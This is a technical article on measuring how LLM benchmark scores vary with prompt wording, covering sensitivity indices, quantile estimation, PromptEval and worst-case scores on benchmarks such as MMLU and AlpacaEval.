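The standard deviation is a better choice for comparing studies because it doesn't grow systematically with the number of variants, and neither does the average difference between pairs of wordings. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the novelty of models' outputs, compares the original prompt and five handwritten rewordings, which form 15 pairs. For each pair, it takes the absolute difference between each model's two mean scores and averages these differences over the models. The median over the pairs was 1.21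 points on the benchmark's own scale. One model scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the other five. Absolute differences don't show that the original was this model's least favourable wording, so a report should also print the score for each variant.

### The order of averaging on MMLU

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on all of MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using 100 prompt templates. They needed the full results to check PromptEval, their method for estimating the distribution of variant scores from a small fraction of the calls. When they averaged each template's accuracy over the subjects, each model's range across templates was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the range averaged around 10 points for most models.

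Both results come from the same data. Let $S_t(m,v)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on subject $t$ under variant $v$, with $T$ subjects. An evaluator can average over subjects and then take the range:

$$R_1(m) = \max_v \frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t(m,v) - \min_v \frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t(m,v)$$

or take the range within each subject and then average:

$$R_2(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(\max_v S_t(m,v) - \min_v S_t(m,v)\right)$$

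Suppose a model scores 80% in law and 70% in physics under one template, and 70% in law and 80% in physics under another. Both templates average 75%, so $R_1$ is zero, but the range is 10 points in each subject, so $R_2$ is 10. $R_1$ can never exceed $R_2$, and the two are equal only if one template is best in every subject and one is worst in every subject.

The MMLU results are far from that case. Maia Polo and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similar the template rankings were across subjects. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. The highest value was 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it, and the values for all other models were notably lower. Because different templates did well in different subjects, their advantages mostly cancelled out.

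Chance probably also contributes. An average subject has about 250 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.9 points. If errors were independent across 100 templates, chance alone would produce a range of nearly 15 points. They are not independent, because every template uses the same questions, but some of the 10 points could still be noise that averages out over the 57 subjects.

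Someone who wants to know whether an overall MMLU score depends on the template needs $R_1$, but a company that will use the model only for legal questions needs the range for law. The maximum also depends on whether the evaluator averages over subjects before or after choosing the best template. If the evaluator picks the best template separately for each subject, the average of these maxima is at least as high as the best single template's score. The mean is the same in either order, provided that every variant runs on every item and the subjects have fixed weights. A report that gives a range or a maximum for a benchmark with several parts should therefore state which step came first.

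### Wrong answers that change

Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. Under five variants, one model answers C every time, while another answers A, C, D, A and C. Both models are wrong all five times, so the question adds nothing to the spread of either model's accuracy, even though the second model's answer depends on the wording.

The simplest measure that notices this is output consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer under every variant. An evaluator who has saved the answers can calculate it without running the model again. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use a more graded measure for classification tasks. For each item, they estimate the probability $p(y)$ that a random rewording leads the model to answer $y$, and calculate the normalised entropy over the $C$ possible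 answers:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if all the answers are equally common. In the example, it is 0 for the first model and 0.76 for the second.

Errica and colleagues tested four models on five datasets with 30 wordings each. With a simple prompt, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.127 on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of thing they are about, and 0.043 on Web of Science, which uses scientific texts. It was therefore steadier on Web of Science, even though its F1 score was lower there, at 0.627 against 0.848 on TREC. Sensitivity is calculated without the correct answers, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled data, but a model that always answers "A" gets a perfect result.

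Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, extend the idea to free text and to the model's confidence. For $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, the model produces the responses $y_1, \ldots, y_N$. For each ordered pair of different prompts, the index has a term that compares the probability of a response under its own prompt with its probability under the other:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

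Here $L_j$ is the length of the response in tokens, the units of text the model processes. Averaging these terms over pairs, and then over questions, gives POSIX. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90 under one prompt and 0.45 under another, the term for that pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. POSIX can therefore be above zero even when the answer is identical under every prompt. It also tends to rise when there are more distinct responses, or when the responses are more evenly distributed or less similar in meaning.

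Across eight open models, layout changes had by far the largest effect on MMLU, with POSIX values between 0.81 and 1.67. Values for paraphrases stayed below 0.2 for every model except OLMo-7B-Instruct. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. It is hard to tell from these values what a user would notice, because a change in probability may not change the answer, and two very different responses can be equally good. POSIX also requires the probability of each response under every other prompt, so 21 prompts require 420 comparisons per question.

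Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how the model's output depends on combinations of words in the question. They mask words and record the effect on $v$, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the interaction between the two words is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

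An interaction between two words is the part of their effect that appears only when both are present. The method also calculates interactions for larger groups of words, and keeps those that are large under at least one of two templates. It then divides the absolute change in each interaction between the templates by the interaction's average absolute size. The index, called IPS, is the mean of these values over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign.

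Qin and colleagues applied IPS to 50 open models with five templates that differed in details such as capitalization. The values ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. In the cases they examined where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed their sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Models with a higher IPS tended to have lower output consistency, which is some evidence that IPS measures a related property. This correlation is weaker evidence that IPS can be used to anticipate failures that output consistency misses, because that would require showing that IPS predicts errors under new wordings.

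Studies using the two indices also reached different conclusions about what makes models more stable. Qin and colleagues found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were generally less sensitive, but Chatterjee and colleagues found no such rule. In their tests, instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive than the originals, especially on open-ended requests, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was more sensitive than the 1-billion-parameter version on MMLU. A writer who calls one model "less sensitive" than another therefore needs to name the measure. For most evaluations of accuracy, output consistency is the most practical addition, because it is easy to interpret and also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

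## How are lower quantiles estimated, and how far can they be trusted?

A lower quantile is a score that only a small share of the variants fail to reach. To define it, start with the distribution function, which gives the share of the $K$ variants under which model $m$ scores $x$ or less:

$$F_m(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}[S(m,v) \le x]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the variant score is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The quantile function works in the other direction. For a share $p$, it gives the lowest score at which $F_m$ reaches $p$:

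$$Q_m(p) = \min\{x : F_m(x) \ge p\}$$

With 100 variants, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score. Maia Polo and colleagues propose it for consumer products, as a measure of the low-end performance a user unfamiliar with prompt engineering might get. If a model's 5% quantile is 62%, fewer than 5% of the variants score below 62%.

A low quantile describes a person who always writes in the same awkward style. Someone who varies their wording between messages will score close to the mean over many questions. The 5% is also a share of wordings, and it matches the share of users only if people write in the proportions that the variant set assumes. A company with usage logs can replace $1/K$ in the first formula with the weights $w_v$. In the invented table, model A scores 60% under v5 and 73% under v9. Its 5% quantile is 60% with equal weights, but 73% if each of these two styles accounts for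 only 3% of real prompts.

### Small sets and competing definitions

The definition above always returns a score that the model got. With ten variants, $F_m$ rises in steps of 10%, so the 5% and 10% quantiles are both the lowest score. Other definitions interpolate between neighbouring scores. *Sample quantiles* (2017), a guide from the statistics software company SAS, lists nine definitions in common use, three based on rounding and six on interpolation. People who rely on their software's default may not notice which definition they have used. SAS and R have different defaults, and SAS (2021) notes that Julia and the Python packages NumPy and SciPy use the same default as R.

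R's default method places the lowest score at 0% and the highest at 100%, and spaces the others evenly between them. Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms* gives the position of the $k$-th lowest of $N$ scores as $(k-1)/(N-1)$. With ten scores, the second-lowest is at 11.1%, so the 10% quantile is nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest. For model A, that is $60 + 0.9 \times (73 - 60) = 71.7$.

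*Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages* (Hyndman and Fan, 1996) recommends a median-unbiased definition, which gives an estimate about equally likely to fall above or below the population quantile. It treats the $k$-th lowest of $N$ scores as the $(k - 1/3)/(N + 1/3)$ quantile. The table below shows the 10% quantiles for the invented models under the three definitions. The last row shows the mean of each model's two lowest scores.

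| Summary of the low end (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step definition | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Linear interpolation (R, NumPy) | 71.7 | 75.9 | 70.9 |
| Median-unbiased | 64.8 | 75.4 | 70.4 |
| Mean of the two lowest scores | 66.5 | 75.5 | 70.5 |

With the same ten scores, Model A ranks last by the step definition and second by linear interpolation. This is because interpolation gives A's very low score under v5 only a tenth of the weight and its score under v9 the rest. If A's score under v5 fell by another 10 points, the step quantile would fall by 10 points but the interpolated one by only 1.

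The mean of the two lowest scores is a steadier choice for small sets. It weights both equally, so a 10-point change in either moves it by 5 points as long as they remain the two lowest. Every software package gives the same result. But the mean still depends heavily on the quality of the variants. If v5 were a faulty paraphrase and the evaluator removed it, A's figure would rise from 66.5% to 76%.

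With 100 variants, the choice of definition matters much less. The step definition gives the fifth-lowest score, and linear interpolation gives a value just below the sixth-lowest. These are usually close.

### How many variants a claim about the tail needs

So far, the quantile has described only the tested variants. If that set is fixed and the evaluator has run every variant on every item, there is nothing to estimate. But a chatbot company wants to know how the model performs across all the wordings its users might write, and the tested variants are only a sample of those.

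Suppose that an evaluator draws variants independently from the whole population of wordings. Each has a 5% chance of falling at or below the population's true 5% quantile, and so a 95% chance of falling above it. The chance that all $K$ variants fall above it is $0.95^K$, which leaves

$$P(\text{at least one at or below}) = 1 - 0.95^K$$

With ten variants, the chance that at least one scores at or below the true 5% quantile is 40%. In the other 60% of cases, every score is above that quantile, and no formula applied to those scores alone can show how much lower the tail goes. The chance rises to 64% with 20 variants and first reaches 95% with 59. Reaching 95% takes 29 variants for a 10% quantile and 299 for a 1% quantile.

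With 59 variants, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of wordings would score below the lowest score observed. That lowest score is useful as a safety margin, but it is a poor estimate of the 5% quantile because it will often be well below the true value. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles (2016)* discusses how to put an interval around a quantile when the data are a random sample. The standard approach uses the fact that the number of the $K$ scores at or below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. With 100 variants, this number is between 2 and 10 about 95% of the time, so a 95% interval for the true 5% quantile runs from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest. Even 100 variants are therefore too few to clearly separate the 5% quantile from the 10% quantile.

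These calculations assume independent draws, and generated variants rarely meet that condition. If a language model writes 59 paraphrases and many are nearly identical, they carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Drawing more variants also won't help if the generator never produces the kind of prompt that lowers performance. For example, Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 templates for MMLU that an algorithm produced by swapping layout features such as separators and spaces. The 5% quantile across these templates therefore describes performance under unfavourable layouts, and is weak evidence about performance when a user phrases a request badly.

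### Chance makes the low end look worse

Every variant score comes from a limited number of items, and some scores are low through bad luck. Let $a_v$ be the accuracy that a model would have under variant $v$ on an unlimited supply of similar items. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, show how the variance of the measured scores $S_v$ on $n$ items relates to the variance of these true accuracies:

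$$\text{Var}(S_v) = \text{Var}(a_v) + \frac{E[a_v(1-a_v)]}{n}$$

The second term is the average sampling variance of a single score. It leaves the mean unchanged but widens the distribution, which pushes the low quantiles down and the high ones up. If a model's true accuracies across wordings are normally distributed with a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 2 points, their 5% quantile is 73.7%. On 200 items, the standard error of each score is 3.0 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points and a 5% quantile of about 71.1%, which is 2.6 points too low. Testing more items would reduce this bias, but testing more variants wouldn't, because each new score has the same standard error.

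The true bias in this example is smaller than 2.6 points, because the formula treats all results as independent but the variants usually share their items. It isn't zero, because some items happen to suit one wording better than another and the model's output may vary at random.

The problem becomes extreme when an evaluator runs each variant on very few items to save money. Suppose that each of 100 templates gets two items and the true accuracy is 77% under all of them. Each template can then score only 0%, 50% or 100%. The chance of two wrong answers is $0.23^2 \approx 5.3\%$, so about five templates would score 0%, and the estimated 5% quantile could easily be 0% even though the true value is 77%.

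### How PromptEval fills in the missing results

PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues, addresses exactly this situation. Running 100 templates on an average MMLU subject takes about 25,000 calls to the model. PromptEval makes a few hundred of these calls and uses a statistical model to predict the other results. It has five steps:

1. Set up a correctness matrix with one row for each template and one column for each item. Each cell will hold the result $Y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
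2. Choose the cells to run by balanced sampling. At each draw, take one of the templates with the fewest results so far. Among the items not yet run with this template, take one of those with the fewest results. Ties are broken at random. Unrestricted random sampling would leave some templates with hardly any results.
3. Fit a logistic model to the observed cells, with one quantity for how favourable each template is and another for how difficult each item is.
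4. Use the fitted model to predict the probability of a correct answer in every empty cell.
5. Calculate a score for each template from its observed results and predictions together, sort the scores, and read off the quantiles by the step definition.

The model in the third step is

$$P(Y(m,v,i) = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_v - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_v$ is the template's effect and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. The simplest version estimates a separate $\theta_v$ for every template. Psychologists know this as the Rasch model and use it to analyse exams, with pupils in place of templates. It struggles when each template has only two results. The other versions therefore calculate $\theta_v$ from features of the template's text. One uses a list of visible features such as colons and line breaks. Another uses an embedding, a vector produced by a separate language model, shortened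 to 25 numbers. Templates with similar features then share information, so a template with two results can borrow from its neighbours.

With $n$ items, of which the evaluator has run the set $R_v$ under template $v$, the estimated score is

$$\hat{S}(m,v) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in R_v} Y(m,v,i) + \sum_{i \notin R_v} \hat{P}(m,v,i)\right)$$

Suppose a template is tested on two of 100 items and gets one right and one wrong, and the fitted model predicts an average accuracy of 70% on the other 98. The template's estimated accuracy is $(1 + 68.6)/100 = 69.6\%$. The raw average of its two results is 50%.

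Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the method is consistent, meaning that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and items grow, even if the share of cells tested shrinks towards zero. The proof requires that the logistic model is correct and that its estimated parameters converge to the true values. For the second requirement, they cite known results for models with a fixed number of features, but every version they tested gives each item its own difficulty parameter, so the number of parameters grows with the benchmark. The theorem supports the logic of the method, but the size of the error for a budget of 200 calls has to be found by experiment.

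### Results on three benchmarks

To measure the error, Maia Polo and colleagues used their own full MMLU results and those of Mizrahi and colleagues for BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. The BIG-bench Hard data cover 11 models and 15 tasks, with 136 to 188 templates and 100 items per task. The LMENTRY data cover 16 models and 10 tasks, with 226 to 259 templates and 26 to 100 items per task. Maia Polo and colleagues treated each combination of model and task (or MMLU subject) as a separate experiment, revealed 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells to the method, and compared its estimates with the values from the full matrix. They repeated this with five random samples.

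On average, 200 evaluations cover 0.81% of the cells on MMLU, 0.88% on LMENTRY and 1.15% on BIG-bench Hard. The budget applies to each subject separately, so all 57 MMLU subjects take 11,400 calls, somewhat fewer than running the whole benchmark once with a single template.

All versions of PromptEval did much better than averaging each template's observed results. The versions that used template features were generally the most accurate, although the one that used a list of visible features did poorly on LMENTRY. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that 200 evaluations are enough to estimate the median accurately, but that extreme quantiles are usually hard to estimate and need more. However, when a model's accuracy is 70%, an average of 200 results has a standard error of up to 3.2 points, and a median based on so few results is unlikely to be much more precise.

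They also trained an embedding model for this purpose, using full results from other language models. It improved estimates of the extreme quantiles on MMLU at small budgets. Training took 70 hours on several GPUs, after about 350 hours of searching for good settings. They expect that most evaluators will do better with an off-the-shelf embedding and a larger budget. When they kept only a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still beat the raw averages, but by less, so the method helps most with large variant sets.

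In a separate test, Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different prompts for judging the answers of four language models on AlpacaEval 2.0, and used about 2% of the possible judgements. Raw averages had a mean error of 6.5 to 7.7 points across the quantiles of the resulting win rates. PromptEval with embeddings reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.4 points.

Tironi and colleagues later compared PromptEval with a simpler method of their own on the same three benchmarks. The two papers share an author, so this isn't an independent check, but it provides exact errors for both methods. The simpler method uses only the number of items each template got right, such as 9 of 15, and ignores which items they were. It assumes that the templates' true accuracies follow a Beta distribution, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1, or a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. It then finds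 the curve that makes the observed counts most probable and calculates the quantiles from it. Because the method models the luck in each count, bad luck doesn't automatically widen the estimated distribution.

The table shows their mean errors in percentage points, averaged over all quantiles.

| Benchmark | Evaluations | PromptEval, Rasch version | PromptEval with features | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
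| MMLU | 300 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 3.68 |
| MMLU | 900 | 4.30 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 3.11 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 300 | 8.67 | 3.70 | 5.25 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 900 | 6.73 | 2.20 | 3.28 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 1,500 | 4.76 | 2.06 | 2.60 |
| LMENTRY | 300 | 8.91 | 5.51 | 6.58 |
| LMENTRY | 900 | 6.82 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| LMENTRY | 1,500 | 4.84 | 5.08 | 3.20 |

The Beta mixture beat the Rasch version everywhere, and PromptEval with features was best on BIG-bench Hard and at the larger MMLU budgets. The mixture's advantage over the Rasch version was generally largest at the 5% and 95% quantiles. The exception was the 5% quantile on LMENTRY, where the Rasch version was more accurate at every budget.

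The errors at 300 evaluations are large compared with the spread across templates. Within single MMLU subjects, the range across templates averaged about 10 points for most models, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points if the scores are roughly normal. A simple baseline would give every template the same score, the overall accuracy on the 300 evaluations. By a rough calculation, its mean error would be about 2.6 points, lower than for any of the three methods. With 1,500 evaluations, its error would be about 1.9 points, and both PromptEval with features and the Beta mixture do better than that. Neither paper reports this baseline. It would be useless for finding a tail, since it sets the 5% quantile equal to the median, but its lower error at 300 evaluations suggests that a few hundred evaluations per subject give little information about the shape of a narrow distribution.

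### Where the assumptions fail

The logistic model assumes that template and item effects are additive. If a template lowers $\theta_v$ by 1, the chance of a correct answer falls on every item, by an amount that depends only on what that chance was before. A 50% chance falls to 27%, and a 95% chance to 87%. The logistic model therefore cannot represent a template that does no harm on most items but makes the language model fail on a few.

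In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, 20 contain a table. Most templates give 80% accuracy on both kinds of item, but one uses a separator that garbles tables, which cuts its accuracy on those 20 items to 10% and its true score to 66%. If each template is tested on two random items, there is a 64% chance that neither item for this template contains a table. PromptEval would then have no evidence of the problem and would probably put the template near 80%, making the lower quantile too high. With 16 items per template, the chance of missing every table falls to 2%. The estimated score should then be roughly right on average, but PromptEval still spreads the loss over all 100 items, so its predictions are too low for items without tables and too high for those with them.

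Even an exact quantile can miss failures that are spread more evenly across templates. Suppose that each of ten templates fails on a different tenth of the items and succeeds on the rest. Every variant score is 90%, and so is every quantile, yet each item fails under one of the templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures the two kinds of variation separately. Its global variation compares the templates' average scores, while its local variation is the variance across templates for each item, averaged over the items. In this example, the global variation is zero, but the local variance is 0.09 for every item. An evaluator who has run a crossed design can calculate both from the same results.

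The versions with template features also assume that templates with similar text have similar effects. The LMENTRY results cast doubt on this. Between 300 and 1,500 evaluations, the error of PromptEval with features fell only from 5.51 to 5.08 points, while the error of the Rasch version nearly halved and ended slightly below that. Since five times as much data hardly reduced its error, the model with features probably has the wrong form. LMENTRY is also the benchmark where replacing "excludes" with "lacks" moved accuracy by tens of points. An embedding is likely to place two such templates close together, and a linear function of 25 numbers would then give them almost the same $\theta_v$.

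The Beta mixture avoids this assumption but makes a cruder one, that all items are equally difficult. If one template gets harder items than another, the method attributes the difference to the template or to luck. Tironi and colleagues also point out that their curve describes the true accuracies $a_v$, while their tests compare it with scores on a finite set of questions, which are more spread out because of chance. Even a perfect estimate of the true accuracies would therefore show some error in the table. The true accuracies matter more to the chatbot company, because its users won't ask the benchmark's questions.

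Neither method helps evaluators choose the variants, so a precise estimate of the 5% quantile is still misleading if the pool is unsuitable. PromptEval takes the pool of templates as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool becomes the main difficulty once evaluators no longer have to choose a single prompt.

### Using other models' results

PromptEval estimates each model's performance on each task without using results from other models or tasks. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N²-Bench*, argue that those results could help, because models that behave alike on some MMLU subjects probably behave alike on others. They arranged the MMLU results in a table of 15 models by 57 subjects, where each entry is a whole distribution over the 100 templates. They hid a random share of the entries and estimated each missing distribution from its nearest neighbours.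 In one version, the neighbours are the models whose distributions were most similar to the target model's on the subjects both had completed, and the estimate is an average of the neighbours' distributions for the missing subject.

They measured the error by the largest vertical gap between the estimated and true distribution functions, averaged over the hidden entries. The error fell as they revealed more of the table. They conclude that the method can recover the distribution with 30% of the entries missing, and illustrate this with one entry. The method saves fewer calls than PromptEval. The evaluator must run all 100 templates on every entry that isn't missing, so the tests used 30%, 50% or 70% of the full number of calls, compared with about 1% for PromptEval's smallest budget. The method is more promising for a new model when complete results for many older models already exist.

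PromptEval returns a single estimate for each quantile, with no confidence interval. *QuEst (2025)* provides intervals for quantile-based measures by combining a limited number of high-quality labels with model predictions. Its applications include using language models to evaluate other language models, where accurate labels are expensive. QuEst isn't designed for a matrix of templates and items, so an evaluator would have to adapt it.

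A more direct check is to run one inexpensive model on every combination of template and item, repeatedly sample as many results as the planned budget allows, and compare the 5% quantile estimated from each sample with the true one. Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval this way across many models. Running the same check on the evaluator's own items and templates would show whether the error is small enough for the decision at hand. The result applies to other models only if the templates affect their scores in a similar way. If the 5% quantile matters a great deal, it is safer to use the budget to run every template on every item in a smaller set, or to report a 10% or 25% quantile that the data can support.

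## What does the worst-variant score measure?

Researchers use "worst-case accuracy" for two quantities that can differ by tens of points. The worst-variant score is the lowest of a model's variant scores:

$$W(m) = \min_v S(m,v)$$

The worst-per-item score takes the model's lowest result on each item across all variants, and then averages over the items:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_v Y(m,v,i)$$

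With right-or-wrong marking, an item adds to $P(m)$ only if the model gets it right under every variant, so $P(m)$ can never exceed $W(m)$.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the items correctly under each of ten variants, and its errors under different variants are independent. The worst-variant score is then 80%. But the chance of getting an item right under all ten variants, and so the worst-per-item score, is $0.8^{10} \approx 10.7\%$. If the model instead failed on the same fifth of the items every time, both scores would be 80%.

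The variant scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Model B in the invented table averages 77.5%, so over the ten variants it gives 2.25 wrong answers per item on average. If B gets every item wrong at least once, its worst-per-item score is 0%. If all of B's errors fall on the 25% of items it misses under v8, the score is 75%.

The worst-variant score is the accuracy for someone who uses the worst of the tested wordings for every question, such as a company that built a bad template into its product. The worst-per-item score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording tried. An ordinary user wouldn't experience this accuracy, because they would have to find the most harmful wording for each question. The worst-per-item score is more relevant if someone might deliberately reword a request until the model fails.

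### Worst cases over typing errors

The per-item version predates today's chatbots. *Robust Encodings* (2020), a paper about typos chosen to mislead a model, defines robust accuracy as the share of examples that a model gets right under every permitted combination of typos. There are usually too many combinations to check, so researchers often measure accuracy against one attack method. That figure is too high if the attack misses a harmful typo. Similarly, a worst-per-item score over ten prompt wordings is an upper limit on the score over all equivalent wordings.

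*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, applied the idea to 30 language models. HELM changes each item in small, natural ways, such as altering capitalization or adding common misspellings, and takes the model's lowest result across the versions. These versions always include the unchanged item, so the robustness score can't exceed the accuracy. For tests that give partial credit, HELM uses the lowest credit.

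More accurate models generally had higher robustness scores, but there were exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA, a test with questions about stories. On a test of whether online comments are toxic, OPT-175B fell from 51.3% to 8.8% for comments that mention Black people. Guessing could explain much of the second drop, because a model guessing at random between two options would be right four times out of four on only 6% of items.

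### Eleven wordings of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested fluent paraphrases instead of typing errors. They used a small subset of AlpacaEval, a collection of varied user requests. Their published percentages imply that the subset had about 100 requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised every paraphrase so that it kept the meaning and sounded natural. Turning one paraphrase into another took about seven word edits for every ten words.

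Seven models answered all eleven versions of each request. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with its own response to the request and estimated the probability that the model's response was better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a win rate of 50% means a model is as good as GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst per item | Best per item |
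|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The worst and best figures take each request's lowest and highest scores across its wordings and average them over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat's 9.4% is therefore not its score with any one style of prompt. As in LALA, each request has its own rewordings, so no single variant is the worst across the whole test. The typical effect of rewording was much smaller than the worst-case effect. Llama-2-70B-chat's average over all eleven wordings was 3 points below its score with the original wording, while its worst-per-item score was 23 points below.

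Scores for a single request could still differ greatly between wordings. When asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, Llama-2-7B-chat said yes to the original wording and scored 0.99, but said no to a paraphrase and scored 0.0005.

Cao and colleagues also calculated how the extremes change with the number of wordings. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst-per-item score was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five, 9.9% with ten and 9.4% with eleven. Because the curve flattens, they concluded that ten paraphrases were enough. But each of the last few wordings still lowered the score by more than half a point, so 9.4% is the result for eleven wordings, not an estimate of the model's lower limit.

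These models are several generations old, so the win rates are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between the two kinds of minimum applies to any model.

### Attempts to predict and prevent the worst wording

Cao and colleagues found little sign that the same wordings are bad for every model. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13% of requests, and the three Llama models on 2%. With eleven wordings, chance alone would produce about 9% for two models and 0.8% for three. An evaluator therefore probably can't find the bad wordings once and warn users of every model about them.

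They also used Kendall's W to measure how closely the models agreed in ranking the eleven wordings. W was 0.55 for the two Gemma models, 0.44 for the three Llama models and 0.24 for all seven models, which they interpret as stronger agreement within families. However, W tends to be higher when there are fewer models. For unrelated rankings, it averages 0.50 with two models, 0.33 with three and 0.14 with seven. The three results correspond to average correlations between pairs of models of about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.11. Agreement was therefore weak in all three groups, and W was highest for Gemma mostly because that group has only two models.

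Information from inside the models didn't help much either. Cao and colleagues tried four approaches:

- Perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text, had no consistent relationship with performance. Positive and negative correlations were about equally common.
- A related measure, based on only the least likely words in the prompt, had a weak positive correlation that was not statistically significant.
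- They trained a small network to pick the better of two prompts from Llama-2-7B-chat's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the prompt. Its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- They asked four models which of two prompts would lead to a better response. Even when the choice was between the best and the worst wording, the highest accuracy was 59%.

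Some of this failure may come from noise in the scores. If a wording came last on one request partly by luck, no one could have fully predicted that from the prompt's properties. Cao and colleagues report no error bars, so it is hard to tell how large this effect is.

They then tried to raise the worst-per-item scores of the three Llama models. Letting a model rewrite the prompt before answering lowered the scores. The 70B model's average fell from 29.2% to 15.7%, and its worst-per-item score from 9.4% to 1.0%. They also trained the models to respond similarly to different paraphrases. This raised the 13B model's worst-per-item score by 1.2 points, but lowered the other two models' by about 1.5 points and slightly lowered all three averages.

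Voting did much better. At each step, the model averages its next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce a single response. The 70B model's worst-per-item score rose to 31.4%, a little above its previous average, although voting took several times as much computation. The 13B model's worst-per-item score also rose, but its average fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

Part of the improvement follows from the design, because all eleven wordings of a request share one response, which makes the worst, average and best scores equal. A real product would have to generate the paraphrases from whatever the user wrote. Two users with the same request could then get different paraphrases and different responses, so the real worst case would probably be lower than 31.4%.

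### Worst cases in recent tests

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report worst-per-item scores for eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They took 500 problems from each of the benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder maths problems). One language model reworded the problems and another discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 per problem. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.8% of the problems correctly in their original wording, 99.0% in at least one wording, and 38.0% in every wording. Phi-4's results were almost the same, at 93.4%, 99.2% and 38.2%.

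Accuracy averaged over paraphrases falls much less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.1% when the problems in MATH-500, another maths benchmark, were paraphrased. The nine models in that test lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. These results are compatible with a much lower worst-per-item score. If each of 20 rewordings independently made 4.5% of a model's correct answers wrong, only 40% of those answers would stay correct under all 20, which is about the share that GPT-OSS-20B kept on GSM8K.

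The worst-variant score depends heavily on the number of rewordings, which ranged from 3 to 92 per problem in the tests by Thakur and colleagues. MMLU questions generally had more rewordings than the maths problems, and so more chances to fail, which makes scores on different benchmarks hard to compare. In a separate analysis with about 13 rewordings per problem, 67.2% of problems switched between right and wrong at least once. Testing one random rewording identified 30% of those problems, while testing five identified 74% and testing ten identified 93%.

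The quality of the rewordings is a larger concern. The methods used to generate them include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which are hard to do without changing the meaning. The most harmful method, which made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, turns a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The paper's excerpt of the reworded problem contains no measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the full version also left them out.

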